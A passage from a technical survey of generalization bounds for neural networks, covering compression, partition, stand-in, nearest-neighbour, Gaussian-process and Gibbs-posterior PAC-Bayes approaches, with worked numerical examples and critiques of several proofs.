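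It still requires that the pre-activations, the inputs to the hidden units' activation functions, are not too close to zero on the training data. The common ReLU activation leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so slight noise can switch a unit on or off if its pre-activation is near zero. Pre-activations closer to zero therefore allow less noise in the argument, and the KL divergence grows with the inverse square of the noise.

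### Short descriptions of the weights

A posterior that puts all its probability on one weight vector has an infinite KL divergence from a continuous prior. With a discrete prior, it is finite:

KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(w)).

One way to get such a prior is to choose, before seeing the data, a code that writes each network as a string of bits, with no string being the beginning of another. Giving each network probability 2^(−length of its string) makes a valid prior because these probabilities add up to at most 1. If Q puts all its probability on one network whose string has b bits, the KL divergence is b ln 2 nats, and the bound applies to that network without added noise.

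Suppose a compressed network takes 8,000 bits and makes no errors on 50,000 training examples. Its KL divergence is 8,000 × ln 2 = 5,545 nats. With δ = 0.05, the confidence term adds 9 nats, so c = 5,554 / 50,000 = 0.111 and the bound is 1 − exp(−0.111) = 0.105. The square-root form would give 0.236.

Without compression, the network's description is far too long to give a useful bound. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the 471,000 weights of the 2017 classifier take about 15 million bits. To keep the bound below one half at a training error of 0.028, the network must fit in about 44,700 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per weight, so the compression has to exploit a great deal of redundancy. Trying different schemes barely loosens the bound, since a choice among 1,000 of them adds only 10 bits.

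*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2019) proves bounds for trained networks that have been compressed by removing many of their weights and rounding the rest to a few values. The bounds also use the network's tolerance for noise, so they apply to a stochastic version of the compressed network, not to a single fixed one. For a compressed MobileNet on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the bound on the error is 96.5%. Random guessing has an error of 99.9%, so the bound is only just nonvacuous. On MNIST, a small convolutional network with a test error of about 1% got a bound of about 46%.

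In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) made the network compressible from the start by training its weights only within a random subspace, w = w₀ + Az, where A is a fixed random matrix and z is a short vector. Only z then needs encoding. Göring and colleagues list the resulting bounds as 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

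In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues extended the approach to language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA 2. One of their methods, SubLoRA, freezes a pretrained model's weights and trains only a small low-rank addition to them, again within a random subspace. The code then has to describe only the addition. The frozen weights can be part of the prior if pretraining did not use the examples in the bound.

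Bazinet and colleagues used SubLoRA to train DistilBERT and GPT-2 to tell positive Amazon product reviews from negative ones. They used the Huber loss, which cannot exceed 0.18 in their set-up. The trained additions to each model took about 2 kilobytes. The bound was 0.027 for DistilBERT, which had a test loss of 0.015, and 0.052 for GPT-2, which had a test loss of 0.035.

All these bounds certify a compressed network, and in Zhou and colleagues' case that network also has noise in its weights. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that the bounds do not control how the compressed network relates to the original, and that heavy compression sometimes produces poor models. This does not matter to someone willing to deploy the compressed network, but anyone who wants to use the original gets no guarantee for it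 from these bounds.

### A bound from a partition of the inputs

Than and Phan bound the error of the original network using its training data. They assume only that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that the loss is bounded. They divide the inputs into K regions, chosen independently of the training data and the network, and count the training examples in each. The bound is the training error plus a term that depends on these counts.

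They applied it to 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with K = 200 and a stated confidence of at least 95%. The regions came from random centres in the space of images, random centres in the feature space of a pretrained network, or clusters in the ImageNet validation set. For one version of ResNet-50, with a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 23.9%, the three bounds were 49.8%, 45.1% and 39.6%. For the best ResNet-152 they were 41.8%, 37.1% and 31.7%.

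These figures should not serve as certificates, because the theorem behind them appears to be false. For a given partition, the theorem adds the same amount to every network's training error, which is 36.7 percentage points for the random centres in image space and 26.5 for the validation clusters. A lookup table that stores every training image with its label and gives a wrong answer for every other image has zero training error and a true error of practically 100%, yet the theorem would limit its error to 36.7% or 26.5%. The assumptions permit such a table, since they allow the model to depend on the training data in any way.

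The proof seems to go wrong when it fixes the trained network and then averages over training sets. It still treats the training examples as independent draws from their regions, but knowing which network the training produced tells us something about the examples. The PAC-Bayes proof would have the same mistake if the prior depended on the data.

Than and Phan's bounds lie above the test errors of the networks they examined because these networks work well on new images. They also report a correlation of 0.986 between test error and a quantity that measures how a network's errors are spread over the regions. They computed this quantity from errors on the validation set, which makes it close to a reweighted test error, so the correlation is not surprising.

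Bazinet and colleagues used the partition bound as a baseline on smaller data sets. It gave error bounds of 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, while their networks had test errors of 0.5% and 5.8%. They criticise the bound for being almost trivial and for hardly distinguishing an easy task from a harder one, but the lookup table objection is more serious.

### Bounds through a stand-in network

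Bazinet and colleagues' own method starts from a simple observation. If the trained network is wrong on an input, then either a second network is also wrong there or the two disagree. Hence

error of the trained network ≤ error of the stand-in + probability that the two disagree.

The stand-in can be any network with a good bound. Estimating how often it disagrees with the trained network takes new inputs but no labels, because we only compare the two networks' predictions. With m unlabelled inputs and k disagreements, the binomial calculation behind the test-set bound gives an upper limit on the disagreement probability. The trained network can be as complex as we like, as long as these inputs weren't used to train it.

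This extends the 2017 bound to the SGD network. On the test images, the SGD network had an error of 0.018 and the noisy network had an error of 0.034. Two networks can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagreed on at most 5.2% of the images. Allowing for the finite sample of 10,000 images at a failure probability of 0.025 raises this limit to about 5.8%. Adding it to the noisy network's bound of 0.161 gives a bound of about 0.22 for the SGD network. This is lower than the majority vote's bound of 0.322, and it applies to the network people would actually use.

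Bazinet and colleagues tested several kinds of stand-in for a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, computing bounds that hold with 99% confidence. Some stand-ins were noisy networks, trained with the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues around a prior learned from part of the data. The noisy networks' own bounds were 2.3% on MNIST and 14.0% on CIFAR-10. Adding their disagreement with the original networks gave bounds of 4.8% and 28.1% for the originals. Compressed stand-ins gave 3.5% and 35.1%.

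In both cases, the prior already contained nearly everything the stand-ins had learned. The noisy stand-ins had KL divergences of only 4.7 and 1.6 nats, and the compressed ones needed only 30 to 40 bytes beyond their pretrained weights. On CIFAR-10, the part of training that the compression bound covers improved the stand-in little, if at all.

A simpler stand-in gave the lowest bounds. It was a network of the same architecture, trained on a random subset of the training data and tested on the rest. Its bounds, which are ordinary test-set bounds, were 1.8% on MNIST and 17.4% on CIFAR-10. Using the data to choose the subset gave higher bounds, because the bound must then account for every subset that might have been chosen. Pick-To-Learn, an algorithm that builds up such a subset during training, gave bounds of 3.9% on MNIST and 57.1% on CIFAR-10.

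Bazinet and colleagues obtained the unlabelled images in these experiments by ignoring the labels of labelled images, about 9,000 of them for CIFAR-10. If the trained network's error on those images equalled its test error of 5.8%, using the labels to count its errors would have given a bound of about 6.6%, compared with 17.4% through the stand-in. The method is therefore useful when new inputs are easy to get but hard to label.

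Bazinet and colleagues trained the compressed stand-ins for the language models above to imitate the originals on unlabelled reviews. The bounds for the originals were 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2. The GPT-2 bound is not far below the maximum loss of 0.18. The stand-in's code length appears twice in this calculation because the optimiser used both the labelled and the unlabelled reviews.

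The same inequality can compare the errors of two versions of a model when neither has a useful bound. Bazinet and colleagues certified that 4-bit versions of both language models had errors at most about two percentage points above the originals'.

### A bound from the last hidden layer

Göring and colleagues chain several such comparisons together. They divide the training data into five parts and train five additional networks, each with one part left out. For each of these, they build a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the k training images with the most similar activations in the last hidden layer and takes a vote among their labels. The error of the network trained on all the data is then at most the sum of three probabilities:

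- that the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong,
- that it disagrees with the network whose activations it uses,
- that this network disagrees with the network trained on all the data.

The part of the data left out of training provides estimates of the first two, and separate unlabelled inputs provide the third. The binary kl inverse turns each estimate into an upper limit, with a total failure probability of 5%. This again assumes only that the examples are independent draws from one source and that the unlabelled inputs are independent of the training data. The method requires five more training runs, which Göring and colleagues acknowledge is considerable for ImageNet.

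The lowest bounds were 2.6% on MNIST (test error 0.6%), 12.4% on CIFAR-10 (test error 4.3%) and 44.6% on CIFAR-100 (test error 19.4%). For the CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-50, the three measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and the allowances for finite samples made up the rest of the bound. The method fails for networks that learn less well. A small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 had a test error of 37.1% and a bound of 99.3%.

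Göring and colleagues also report a bound of 23.1% on ImageNet for a nearest-neighbour classifier built on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained model. The bound does not apply to DINOv2's own classifier.

The nearest-neighbour step cannot make the bound tighter. Each additional network's error rate on the data it was not trained on is at most the sum of the first two rates, so counting those errors directly gives a bound at least as low. Labels were also available for the inputs treated as unlabelled, which were the standard test images, as in the experiments of Bazinet and colleagues. With those labels, an ordinary test-set bound for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 would be about 4.8% instead of 12.4%.

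The extra step is useful because it shows where a network fails. Göring and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers with a penalty that pushed apart the activations of images from the same class. The networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly, but their test accuracy fell towards the 10% of random guessing, and the nearest-neighbour classifier also got worse. Their bound would therefore rise for a network that has memorised its data, as a valid bound should. The 2017 bound was likewise vacuous on random labels, whereas the partition bound is the same for any two networks with equal training errors.

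The table sets the compression bounds beside the bounds for original networks. The architectures differ, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Certified network | Data beyond the training set | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Compressed, with noise in the weights | None | 46% | – | – |
| Lotfi and colleagues (2022) | Compressed | None | 11.6% | 58.2% | 94.6% |
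| Bazinet and colleagues, noisy stand-in | Original | Unlabelled inputs | 4.8% | 28.1% | – |
| Bazinet and colleagues, stand-in trained on a random subset | Original | Unlabelled inputs | 1.8% | 17.4% | – |
| Göring and colleagues | Original | Unlabelled inputs | 2.6% | 12.4% | 44.6% |

### Was noise training the only source of nonvacuous bounds?

Zhou and colleagues published nonvacuous compression bounds in 2019, and Lotfi and colleagues improved on them in 2022. Taken literally, then, Gonon and colleagues' claim in 2023 that they knew of no source of nonvacuous bounds except held-out data and training with noise was wrong.

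The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to the networks the passage discusses, which are trained in the usual way and left unmodified. The compression bounds do not cover those networks. Than and Phan's bound would be a clear counterexample if its theorem were correct. The bounds of Göring and colleagues, and the best ones of Bazinet and colleagues, measure errors on labelled examples that the network was not trained on, so they largely fall under the exception for held-out data.

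None of these methods gives an ordinary, unmodified network a valid nonvacuous bound from its own training data alone. The bound of about 0.22 for the 2017 SGD network is closer to an exception, since it needs no labels beyond those of the training set, but it still relies on a second network trained with noise and on 10,000 images that neither network saw in training.

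## Replacing the SGD distribution by a Gaussian or a Gaussian process

Without changing the training, we can compute a KL divergence for a different distribution that resembles SGD's and has a formula. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, replaced the trained network with a function drawn at random from all those that fit the training data. An older approach is to model SGD near a minimum of the loss as a random process whose distribution settles into a Gaussian. Both approaches give formulas, but it is hard to tell how far the resulting bound is from one that would hold for the trained network.

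### From weights to functions

A network's error depends only on the function it computes, and many weight vectors give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units in the same layer changes the weight vector but not the function. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves every output unchanged. Gonon and colleagues use this rescaling in their work on path-norms.

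A prior and a posterior over weights each produce a distribution over functions. Drawing weights from Q amounts to drawing a function first and then drawing weights from among those that compute it. The logarithm of Q/P splits in the same way, so

KL over weights = KL over functions + average over functions of KL(Q's weights for that function ‖ P's weights for that function).

The last term is never negative, so the KL divergence over functions is never larger than the one over weights. The proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem also works for functions, so a bound based on functions is at least as tight, if we can compute it.

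SGD with fixed initial weights has an infinite KL divergence from any continuous prior over weights. But there are only finitely many 28×28 images with 256 grey levels, so there are only finitely many ways to label them all. The KL divergence over these labellings is finite as long as the prior gives positive probability to each one that training can produce.

Nobody has a formula for SGD's distribution over functions either, so Valle-Pérez and Louis chose a posterior for which the KL divergence is simple.

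### The prior restricted to error-free functions

Let C be the set of functions that make no errors on the n training examples, and let P(C) be the prior's total probability for that set. P(C) is the marginal likelihood. Valle-Pérez and Louis take Q to be the prior restricted to C and rescaled, so that Q(h) = P(h)/P(C) for every function h in C and zero elsewhere. One could sample from this Q by drawing random untrained networks until one happened to fit all the data. The ratio Q/P is 1/P(C) for every function that Q can produce, so averaging its logarithm gives

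KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(C)).

For this Q, the KL divergence over weights has the same value, because Q and P distribute the weights for any given function in the same way. The gain over a Gaussian posterior therefore comes mainly from the choice of Q. A Gaussian around one trained network covers a small part of the error-free region, while this Q covers all of it, including the relabelled copies and the many neighbouring solutions that no single Gaussian can reach. No other error-free posterior does better. If Q′ is any posterior confined to C, then

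KL(Q′‖P) = ln(1/P(C)) + KL(Q′‖Q),

and the last term is at least zero. This identity also settles the direction of one of the approximation errors below.

### The theorem

Valle-Pérez and Louis prove the following for two classes and any prior P over functions. With probability at least 1−δ over the training set, and at least 1−γ over the draw of one function h from Q, the true error ε of h satisfies

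−ln(1−ε) < (ln(1/P(C)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)) / (n−1).

The theorem therefore bounds the error of a single function, not just the average error over Q. Suppose n = 10,000, ln(1/P(C)) = 1,000 and δ = γ = 0.05. The numerator is 1,000 + 9.2 + 3.0 + 3.0 = 1,015.2, and dividing by 9,999 gives 0.1015. The error is then at most 1 − exp(−0.1015), or about 0.097. If the prior gave every labelling of the 10,000 examples equal probability, ln(1/P(C)) would be 10,000 × ln 2 = 6,931 and the bound would be 0.501, no better than guessing.

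A short proof gives a slightly better result. A function with true error ε fits all n examples with probability (1−ε)ⁿ. We give each function the score (1−ε)⁻ⁿ if it fits the training set and zero if it does not. Each function's mean score over training sets is at most 1, so the average score under P also has mean at most 1. By Markov's inequality, that average is at most 1/δ with probability at least 1−δ. Only functions in C have a positive score, so the average score under Q is at most 1/(δP(C)). Applying Markov's inequality again, to the draw from Q, shows that the drawn function's score is at most 1/(δγP(C)) with probability at least 1−γ. Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the theorem without ln n and with n in place of n−1. In the example, the bound falls from 0.097 to 0.096.

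### The bound as an average over the learning curve

The marginal likelihood is a product of predictions. Let pᵢ be the probability that a function drawn from the posterior based on the first i examples gets the next one wrong. Then

ln(1/P(C)) = sum of −ln(1−pᵢ) for i from 0 to n−1.

When the pᵢ are small, this is close to their sum, so dividing by n gives roughly the average error as the training set grows from 0 to n examples. Errors usually fall as data accumulate, so this average is usually higher than the final error.

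For many networks, the error falls roughly as a power law, b × n^(−α). The average error up to n is then about b × n^(−α)/(1−α). Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that, if α is between 0 and 1 and some mild conditions hold, their bound falls at the same rate, so for large n it is a constant multiple of the error. If pᵢ varies little between inputs, this multiple is 1/(1−α), which is 2 for α = 0.5 and 1.33 for α = 0.25.

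The sum also shows how the marginal likelihood can mislead. If a model predicts badly after 100 examples but very well after 10,000, its early mistakes remain in the sum. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues make this criticism in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) and suggest leaving out the early terms. In PAC-Bayes, this amounts to learning the prior from part of the data.

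### Computing the marginal likelihood

P(C) cannot be estimated by sampling random networks and counting those that fit all the data, because if P(C) is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, no feasible sample will include one. Valle-Pérez and Louis replace the network with a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. As the hidden layers of a randomly initialised network become infinitely wide, its output becomes a sum of very many small contributions and approaches such a process. The process has mean zero, and its covariance function, called the kernel, measures how strongly a random network's outputs for two images are correlated.

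The marginal likelihood is now the probability that n correlated Gaussian numbers all have the right signs. Suppose the outputs for two images have a correlation of 0.9. Both are positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(0.9)/(2π) = 0.43, while the first is positive and the second negative with probability 0.07. The pair therefore adds 0.85 nats to ln(1/P(C)) if both labels are positive and 2.6 nats if the labels differ. The architecture determines these correlations, and the KL divergence is low when images with highly correlated outputs tend to have the same label.

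For fully connected networks, the kernel has a formula. For more complicated architectures, Valle-Pérez and Louis estimate it from M randomly initialised networks. For each pair of images, they multiply each last-hidden-layer unit's activation on one image by its activation on the other, then average the products over all units and all M networks. They multiply this average by the variance parameter of the output weights and add the variance of the bias. They set M to a tenth of the number of training images, so 10,000 images require 1,000 networks and ten million forward passes.

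The probability of n correct signs has no formula for a general kernel, so they approximate it with expectation propagation. This method replaces each of the n sign conditions with a Gaussian-shaped factor, then adjusts the factors in turn until restoring the exact condition for any one image would not change the mean or variance at that image. The product of the Gaussian factors can then be integrated exactly.

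Estimating the kernel takes on the order of n² operations, and expectation propagation takes on the order of n³, so the "at least n²" in the criticism by Gonon and colleagues understates the computation required. Valle-Pérez and Louis put the practical limit at about 100,000 training examples, far fewer than ImageNet's 1.28 million.

### How closely the bound follows measured errors

Valle-Pérez and Louis ran more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures, including fully connected networks, ResNets, DenseNets and MobileNetV2. They used five image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST, KMNIST and CIFAR-10) and trained each network to distinguish the first half of the classes from the second half. They usually trained with the Adam optimiser, and stopped when the network first made no training errors. Most results are averages over eight initialisations and training samples.

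As more of the labels on 10,000 training images were corrupted, the bound and the test error rose together, and the bound ranked the three data sets in this test correctly. As n grew, the bound fell at roughly the same rate as the test error. The exponents fitted to the bound correlated well with those fitted to the measured errors, although their absolute values differed, and the exponents depended mostly on the data set. For one fully connected network on EMNIST, the bound followed a sudden fall in the error between 4,000 and 15,000 images. For other architectures, it usually matched only the overall trend.

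The bound also helped to rank architectures. On 1,000 KMNIST images, it correctly ranked a convolutional network with average pooling first, with max pooling second and with no pooling last. At 15,000 images, it correlated with test error across the ResNets, DenseNets and similar networks on all five data sets. The main comparison leaves out the fully connected and plain convolutional networks, which often had extreme errors or bounds and whose errors the bound sometimes predicted poorly. With too few training images, the correlation across architectures disappeared.

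These are impressive results for a bound that needs no trained network. But every network with the same architecture that fits the same training data without error therefore gets the same bound. Suppose someone trains a network on 10,000 correctly labelled images and 50,000 wrongly labelled ones until it fits them all. If we compute the bound from the 10,000 correct images, this network gets the same value as one trained only on those images, although it will probably be wrong on most new images. The theorem still holds because, except for an unlucky training set, functions whose error exceeds the bound make up at most a fraction γ of the posterior. To certify a particular network, we therefore need to know how it was trained.

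*Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025), which Louis co-wrote, argues that small changes in training, such as a different learning rate, can strongly alter or even reverse the trends of many measures computed from trained weights. The marginal-likelihood bound avoids this because it does not use the trained weights, but for the same reason it cannot reflect a real difference between two optimisers.

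### Replacing the finite network by a Gaussian process

Valle-Pérez and Louis assume independent Gaussian weights only for the prior. The prior describes untrained networks, whose weights are drawn that way. Their posterior can have any shape and any dependence between weights, so Gonon and colleagues' objection that trained weights are not independent Gaussians does not apply here.

Assuming infinite width is a more serious problem. Real networks have finite width, and we know neither the size nor the sign of the resulting error in ln(1/P(C)). For a fixed set of images, a very wide network's outputs are close to jointly Gaussian, but this doesn't guarantee that the Gaussian gives accurate probabilities for very rare events. Here P(C) can be as small as e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and two distributions that are practically indistinguishable by experiment can give C probabilities of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and e⁻²⁰⁰⁰. In the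 example above, the second value would raise the bound from 0.097 to 0.183.

Valle-Pérez and Louis concede that their calculation cannot show any effect of layer width. They suggest using known corrections for finite width but leave this to future work.

One could avoid this error by declaring the Gaussian process itself to be the prior, since the theorem allows any prior fixed in advance. Then, however, it covers functions drawn from the Gaussian process, and the finite network becomes part of the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling. (The kernel must not depend on the labels, but this is easy to ensure.)

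### Replacing the exact marginal likelihood by an estimate

Expectation propagation does not guarantee an upper or lower bound on the marginal likelihood. Valle-Pérez and Louis believe that it causes systematic errors that scale as a power of n, and that this explains why the exponents of the bound differ from those of the measured errors. They do not say whether it raises or lowers the bound, and they have no guarantee on the size of the shift. Estimating the kernel from M random networks adds a further error of order 1/√(Mw), where w is the width of the last hidden layer. With 1,000 networks of width 1,024, this is about 0.1% for each entry of the kernel, but nobody has worked out how the errors in all the entries combine in the final probability.

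This is the easiest of the three errors to control. By the identity for posteriors confined to C, any distribution R over error-free functions satisfies KL(R‖P) ≥ ln(1/P(C)). One could therefore choose an R that gives each of the n outputs an independent distribution on the correct side of zero, and use its KL divergence from the Gaussian process as an upper bound on ln(1/P(C)). The logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic, so computing this divergence requires only the means, variances and entropies of those distributions and the inverse and determinant of the kernel matrix. The result would overestimate ln(1/P(C)), perhaps by a lot, but the PAC-Bayes bound would remain valid for a known kernel.

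### Replacing SGD by Bayesian sampling

Let Q′ be the distribution of functions that SGD returns, and suppose that training always reaches zero training error. SGD's KL divergence is then ln(1/P(C)) + KL(Q′‖Q), by the identity. Leaving out the second term makes the KL divergence too small, as does replacing a distribution with the Gaussian of the same mean and covariance, but we don't know how large the missing term is.

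The main evidence that it may be small comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2020), by Chris Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Joar Skalse and Louis. According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, the paper found that SGD returns individual functions with probabilities close to those of the Bayesian posterior. The Bayesian probabilities were computed with the same Gaussian process and expectation propagation, so the comparison does not independently check those two steps. It also relies on functions that appear in a feasible number of training runs and, as with weights, samples alone cannot usefully bound a KL divergence from above.

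Valle-Pérez and Louis also argue that SGD need not match the Bayesian posterior closely, because their theorem holds for almost all of that posterior. (They wrote this three years before Gonon and colleagues complained that the error for SGD was unclear.) "Almost all" refers to probability under Q, so SGD could in principle return only functions from the small exceptional part. The argument still has some force if SGD is never more than M times as likely as the Bayesian sampler to return any given function. SGD's probability of landing in the exceptional part is then at most Mγ. Setting γ = 0.05/M keeps this probability to at most 0.05 and adds ln M to the numerator of the bound.

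In the example with n = 10,000, a factor of M = e¹⁰⁰ raises the bound only from 0.097 to 0.106, and M = e¹⁰⁰⁰ raises it to 0.183. SGD could therefore be very far from Bayesian sampling without making the bound useless. But nobody has established such an M for a real network, so the objection by Gonon and colleagues stands.

Even if the KL divergence is too small, the trained network's error may still be within the bound, because SGD might favour functions that are better than a typical draw from Q. Bernstein (2023) gives a possible reason in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*. As a network's width and normalised margin go to infinity, the error-free functions concentrate on one that approximates their combined prediction, and combined predictions tend to be better than individual ones. This makes it plausible that a wide network with a large margin does well, but it does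 not bound the missing term for a network of finite width.

### SGD near a minimum as a Gaussian

The other replacement keeps the distribution over weights and derives its shape from the movements of SGD. Take a single weight at distance x from a minimum where the loss has curvature h. Let η be the learning rate and let each gradient have independent noise u with mean zero and variance v. One SGD step changes x into

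(1 − ηh)x + ηu.

The curvature pulls the weight back and the noise drives it away. If the learning rate stays constant and is not too large, the two effects eventually balance, and the variance of x becomes

s² = ηv / (h(2 − ηh)),

or roughly ηv/(2h) for a small learning rate. If the noise is Gaussian, so is this stationary distribution. For many weights, the covariance Σ approximately solves HΣ + ΣH = ηV, where H is the matrix of curvatures and V the covariance of the gradient noise. Stephan Mandt and colleagues analysed SGD in this way in 2017, using a continuous-time version called the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

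If the prior is also Gaussian, the earlier formula for correlated Gaussians gives the KL divergence, but Σ now comes from the curvature and the gradient noise instead of from an optimiser. *Super-model ecosystem* (He and Tao, 2022) uses the same approach for models trained on a large data set and then fine-tuned on a smaller one, with the stationary distribution of the first stage as the prior for the second. This is attractive because we may choose any Gaussian prior that does not depend on the fine-tuning data, so only the posterior has to be an approximation. The paper's introduction prints the formula's log-determinant term with the wrong sign. For one weight with a prior variance of 1 and a posterior variance of 0.01, the printed formula gives an impossible negative KL divergence of −2.8 nats instead of the correct 1.8.

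The KL divergence depends strongly on the learning rate, even when the minimum stays the same. With h = 1, v = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the weight's stationary standard deviation is 0.023. If the prior standard deviation is 0.1, the variance terms add up to 1.0 nat, and halving the learning rate adds about 0.35 nats. If all 471,000 weights of the digit classifier behaved like this, halving the learning rate would add more than 160,000 nats, about five times the budget of 31,000.

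### An attempt to account for the Gaussian error

Chen, Mo and Yang (2025), in *The Generalization Error Bound for a Stochastic Gradient Descent Family*, allow gradient noise that is not Gaussian. Near the minimum, the weight vector is a sum of many past noise terms, and for small learning rates this sum tends towards a Gaussian. More unusually, they try to include the error of the Gaussian approximation in the bound.

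This approach applies the PAC-Bayes theorem only to the Gaussian stand-in, for which the KL formula is exact. It then adds a term for how much the gap between true error and training error can differ between the stand-in and SGD. It controls this term with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This helps because a distribution on closely spaced points can have a small Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian even though its KL divergence from any continuous prior is infinite.

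The proof, however, seems to have a gap. It bounds the distance between the two joint distributions by adding up the distances between their one-weight distributions, which is not valid in general. For example, if one weight is a standard Gaussian z and the other is z or −z, depending on a fair coin flip, then each weight by itself is standard Gaussian and the two are uncorrelated. Their one-weight distributions match those of two independent standard Gaussians, so the distances add up to zero. Yet the pair always lies on one of two lines, so its joint distribution is far from Gaussian. The proof therefore leaves out the dependence between weights that makes the KL divergence so hard to approximate.

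Even with a complete proof, the result would not give a numerical bound. Chen and colleagues centre their prior at an optimum that does not depend on the training set, and use the average of Σ over training sets as its covariance. Computing either would require knowing the data distribution. Their bound also contains constants that nobody has measured for a network. A smaller learning rate makes SGD's distribution closer to Gaussian, but it increases the term for the distance between the prior and posterior centres, roughly in proportion to 1/η.

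### Why the stationary Gaussian does not fit trained networks

The model requires a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, but neural networks have many flat directions. For example, if we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant, the loss on every example stays the same. Along that direction both the curvature and the gradient noise are zero, so the variance formula gives 0/0 and the final position depends on where training started.

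In other flat directions, there can be noise but nothing to pull the weights back. Chen and colleagues give the example of two losses, θ₁² + θ₃ and θ₂² − θ₃. Their sum does not depend on θ₃, but SGD uses one loss at a time, so it pushes θ₃ up or down at random and never reaches a stationary distribution. For such cases, they lower the learning rate over time and study the distribution after a fixed number of steps. This removes the need for convergence but uses the same argument about one-weight distances.

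A network that fits its training data perfectly causes another difficulty. With a squared loss, the gradient of every example is zero at such a minimum, so the gradient noise disappears, the predicted variance is zero and the KL divergence is infinite. With cross-entropy and no weight decay, scaling up the last layer can usually lower the loss further once the network classifies every training example correctly, so there is no finite minimum to settle around. In practice, people also lower the learning rate during training and stop long before equilibrium.

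Chen and colleagues tested their Gaussian approximation on three loss functions with two parameters, using uniform, exponential and binomial noise. They ran each setting 10,000 times, and a test of joint normality found no significant departure from a Gaussian. For two neural networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they repeated the training 3,000 times from one fixed initialisation and tested each weight separately. Testing weights separately cannot detect dependence between them. For example, if one weight is a standard Gaussian z and another is z or −z with an independent random sign, both would pass even though they are not jointly Gaussian.

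## Estimating the KL divergence of a Gibbs posterior and accounting for the error

Neither the Gaussian process nor the stationary Gaussian has a usable bound on its approximation error. A Gibbs posterior is more promising because its density has only one unknown constant, which we can estimate from training losses. Some errors in this estimate have a known direction, and we can compute bounds on others. The hardest part is showing that a sampler draws from the Gibbs posterior.

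### The posterior that minimises the bound

Let L(w) be the average training loss of the network w, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For an inverse temperature β ≥ 0, the Gibbs posterior is

Q_β(w) = P(w) exp(−βL(w)) / Z_β, where Z_β = average of exp(−βL) under P.

At β = 0, Q_β is the prior. As β grows, Q_β puts more probability on networks with low loss. At β = 1,000, for example, a loss lower by 0.01 multiplies a network's weight by e¹⁰, about 22,000. If L is the classification error and β goes to infinity, Q_β becomes the prior restricted to error-free networks, which is the posterior that Valle-Pérez and Louis used.

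For any posterior Q, we can write ln(Q/P) as ln(Q/Q_β) − βL − ln Z_β. Averaging under Q gives

β × (mean loss of Q) + KL(Q‖P) = −ln Z_β + KL(Q‖Q_β).

An optimiser that uses the f_lambda bound with a fixed λ minimises the left-hand side with β = nλ. The first term on the right doesn't depend on Q and the second is zero only if Q = Q_β, so the Gibbs posterior gives the lowest possible value of that bound. Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023) set λ = 1 in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, so β = n and the bound for any other posterior Q is higher than the Gibbs posterior's by exactly 2 KL(Q‖Q_β)/n.

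If Q and the Gibbs posterior Q_β have the same mean loss, the identity reduces to KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q_β‖P) + KL(Q‖Q_β), so Q_β has the smaller divergence from the prior. A bound that depends only on the mean loss and the KL divergence, such as the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, is therefore lowest at some Gibbs posterior, although the best β need not be n.

### The KL divergence as an area

Let m(β) be the mean training loss of networks drawn from Q_β. Setting Q = Q_β in the identity gives

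KL(Q_β‖P) = −β m(β) − ln Z_β.

Sampling can estimate m(β), which leaves ln Z_β. The derivative of −ln Z_β with respect to β is the average of L exp(−βL) under P, divided by Z_β, and this is m(β). Since Z₀ = 1,

−ln Z_β = ∫₀^β m(γ) dγ, and so KL(Q_β‖P) = ∫₀^β [m(γ) − m(β)] dγ.

If we plot mean training loss against inverse temperature, the KL divergence is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its final height. Physicists call calculating it this way thermodynamic integration. The curve never rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the loss under Q_β.

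Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, arrived at the same formula independently and use it to explain how a network can fit both true and random labels but do well on new data only when trained on the true ones. Both training errors are low at large β, but with true labels the loss already falls at small β, so the area is small. In one of their experiments with 8,000 handwritten digits, the training error on true labels fell from 0.5 to 0.17 at β = 500 and to 0.1 at β = 1,000. On random labels it was still about 0.1 at β = 64,000.

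As an example, suppose we have 9,000 training examples and measure the mean loss at four inverse temperatures.

| β | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean training loss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.05 |

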